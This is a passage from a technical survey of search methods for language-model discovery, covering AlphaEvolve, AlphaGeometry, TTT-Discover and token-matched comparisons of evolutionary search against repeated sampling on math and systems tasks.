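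Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve followed in 2025. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the same basic loop, in which a language model modifies some of the better programs and an evaluator scores the results. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), researchers used AlphaEvolve to speed up computations on encrypted data. To keep the programs varied, AlphaEvolve's database takes into account properties such as length and complexity as well as score. Several open systems now work similarly. One of them, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

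These systems still depend on the model to propose every improvement. The search stalls if the next step needs an idea that the model almost never produces, whichever earlier programs the prompt contains. It can also stall if reaching a better solution requires going through programs with lower scores, although the islands reduce this risk.

### Steps from a deduction engine

Some programs generate part of a solution without a language model. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) proves theorems in plane geometry. Its deduction engine applies a fixed set of rules to the known facts until nothing new follows. If the theorem isn't among the results, a language model proposes a point to add to the figure, and the engine runs again. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

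The engine derives a fact regardless of how likely a language model would be to propose it. Suppose a proof needs one extra point, which the model proposes with a probability of 0.01, and 40 deductions, each of which the model would get right with a probability of 0.8. The model alone would write the complete proof about once in 750,000 attempts. If the engine made the deductions, one attempt in 100 would succeed. The engine doesn't help find the extra point, so proofs that need a construction the model almost never proposes remain hard to find.

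Exhaustive deduction also works only in subjects where a modest set of rules produces a manageable number of facts. In most of mathematics, known facts have endless consequences, nearly all of them irrelevant to the theorem being proved.

### Training during the search

A frozen model can use earlier results only through its prompt. Another approach is to train the model on the problem while it searches. AlphaProof, a system for formal proofs, reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad partly in this way. According to *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026), the system generates easier problems related to the target problem and runs reinforcement learning on them. This gives the model graded practice that can make a hard problem solvable, but the practice is designed for that one problem.

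Yuksekgonul and colleagues' method, TTT-Discover, trains the model directly on the target problem. In each of 50 rounds, it selects eight earlier solutions, has the model write 64 attempts to improve on each, scores the attempts and updates the model's weights. It selects the earlier solutions with a version of PUCT in which $Q$ is the best score reached by any attempt starting from a solution, not the average. The prior depends on the solution's rank by score, not on a policy network.

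The training objective also favours the best result over the average one. For a reward $R$, it is

$$\ln\, \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big]$$

where the average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over the model's responses. With $\beta = 60$, a response that scores 1.10 counts 20 times as much as one that scores 1.05. In practice, TTT-Discover adjusts $\beta$ for each starting solution.

With pass/fail rewards and a large $\beta$, this objective becomes $\beta + \ln s$, so it weights hard problems as heavily as the $\log p$ objective discussed earlier. But, as with GRPO, the model learns nothing if every response fails. Yuksekgonul and colleagues restrict the method to problems with continuous scores and name sparse and pass/fail rewards as the most important direction for future work.

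One experiment compared versions of the method to find which parts matter. The task was to write a fast GPU program, and each version used the open model gpt-oss-120b to produce 25,600 candidates.

| Training during the search | Builds on earlier solutions | Best running time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | 5,352 |
| For the average reward | no | 5,329 |
| For the best reward | no | 5,274 |
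| None | yes, with PUCT | 2,061 |
| For the average reward | yes, with PUCT | 1,986 |
| For the best reward | yes, with PUCT | 1,203 |

The best human entry in the original competition took 1,371 microseconds. Training had almost no effect when every attempt started from scratch. Building on earlier solutions cut the time by more than half without training, and training for the best reward then brought it below the best human time. These are single runs on one task, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that better tuning might have helped the weaker versions.

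TTT-Discover also improved the best known bound for one of Erdős's problems, on the overlap between two sets of numbers, where lower is better. AlphaEvolve had lowered the bound from 0.380927 to 0.380924, and TTT-Discover reached 0.380876. Sampling 25,600 candidates from the same model TTT-Discover used reached 0.380906, which also beat AlphaEvolve's result. AlphaEvolve had used older models, so comparing published records can't show how much of an improvement came from the search and how much from the model.

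The trained model keeps the gain, but only for one problem. Yuksekgonul and colleagues want a single excellent solution and don't need the model afterwards. Their method costs about $500 per problem. To pass such discoveries on to a general model, developers would have to train it on them, as they do when distilling solutions from a teacher. *CURIO* (2026) treats program search and learning during the search as complementary, and adds a curiosity signal to encourage exploration during the training.

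### What search needs

The methods compare as follows.

| Method | Source of candidates | Evaluator | Memory | Weights keep the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | the model, given only the problem | verifier | none | no |
| Power sampling | the model, favouring probable responses | the model's own probabilities | current response | no |
| AlphaZero | policy network plus noise | value estimates and game results | search tree | yes |
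| FunSearch, AlphaEvolve | the model, given earlier programs | scoring program | database of programs | no |
| AlphaGeometry | deduction rules, plus points from a model | the rules | derived facts | no |
| TTT-Discover | the model in training, given earlier solutions | scoring program | database of solutions | yes, for one problem |

Search has been most successful where there is a way to tell better partial results from worse ones. AlphaZero's network estimates the outcome of an unfinished game, and FunSearch measures the size of each cap set. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say theorem proving doesn't suit FunSearch, because it isn't clear how to give a failed proof a useful score. A language model can estimate whether a partial proof is promising, but a search that tries thousands of continuations is likely to find some that the model overrates.

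The evaluator must also be practical to run many times, which rules out a human referee if the search produces a million proofs. Scoring one program in FunSearch could take minutes, so it typically used 150 processors to score programs and 15 samplers to write them.

Language also has many more options at each step than Go. Yue and colleagues put the number of possible sequences at about $10^{768}$ for Go and $10^{10{,}000}$ for language models. The second figure is the number of possible 2,000-token responses with a vocabulary of 100,000. These totals overstate the difference, since most tokens are routine, countless responses express the same idea, and a search can branch after whole steps instead of single tokens. But a Go program can list every legal move, and even a random one leaves a playable position. Nobody can list all the possible next ideas in a proof, and adding AlphaZero's noise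 to a model's tokens would mostly produce nonsense.

Go has another advantage. In self-play, one side wins every decisive game, so even an untrained network gets both successes and failures to learn from. The opponent improves along with the program, which keeps the games balanced. A hard mathematics problem doesn't guarantee this mix of successes and failures. DeepSeek-AI tried tree search while developing R1 and listed it among its unsuccessful attempts, citing the size of the search space and the difficulty of training a good value model.

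### Comparisons at equal cost

Evolutionary searches usually beat repeated sampling when both produce the same number of programs, but this comparison is unfair because the evolutionary prompts contain earlier programs and grow longer during the run. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) analyses 600 runs of three evolutionary systems on five tasks. Each new program in these runs used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent sample. The same number of tokens allows about six times as many attempts with repeated sampling. The table gives evolution's lead in final score, as a range over the three systems.

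| Task | Lead with equal numbers of programs | Lead with equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 31–33% | 23–28% |
| Sending data between cloud regions | 2–6% | −1 to 5% |
| Circle packing | 2–4% | 1–4% |
| Scheduling transactions | 3–4% | 2–4% |
| Serving language models | 0% | 0% |

The Heilbronn problem is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Evolution clearly led on this problem, which Oved and colleagues attribute to a long series of possible improvements, each building on the last. On the other tasks, a fresh attempt was almost as good as an edit of an earlier one.

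The table probably understates what evolution can do in longer runs, because repeated sampling had nearly stopped improving at the largest budget tested, while evolution was still getting better. Small percentage gains can also matter a lot in mathematics, where TTT-Discover's new bound for the Erdős problem improved on AlphaEvolve's by only 0.013%. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), which evolved control programs for mobile networks, independent sampling gained little after the first few programs, while evolution kept improving up to the limit of 64. The comparison didn't count tokens, but extra samples would probably not have closed the gap.

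The budget can also change which evolutionary system looks best. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), the same researchers found a task on which the system that ranked last with one run came first when each system was judged by the best of its 40 runs.

Search also amplifies errors in the evaluator. On a transaction scheduling task, one search system at first seemed to beat repeated sampling by a factor of five, but the scoring function had accepted a best program that scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. When Oved and colleagues required all 300, the lead shrank to 2%. In the worst run, the top 69 programs all used the same trick, because the search kept building on whatever scored highest.

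*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared methods on nine mathematical problems with a budget of $20 each. Repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an open evolutionary system, on four problems. A method that put randomly chosen earlier working programs into the prompt, regardless of their scores, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. Elaborate rules for choosing which programs to keep may therefore add less than including earlier programs in the prompt, though ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem.

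How people set up a problem can matter more than the method they use to solve it. On one of the nine problems, the goal was to find the lowest possible bound for an inequality, and all the methods lowered the previous record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions. With the same budget, every method, including repeated sampling, reached 0.3482.
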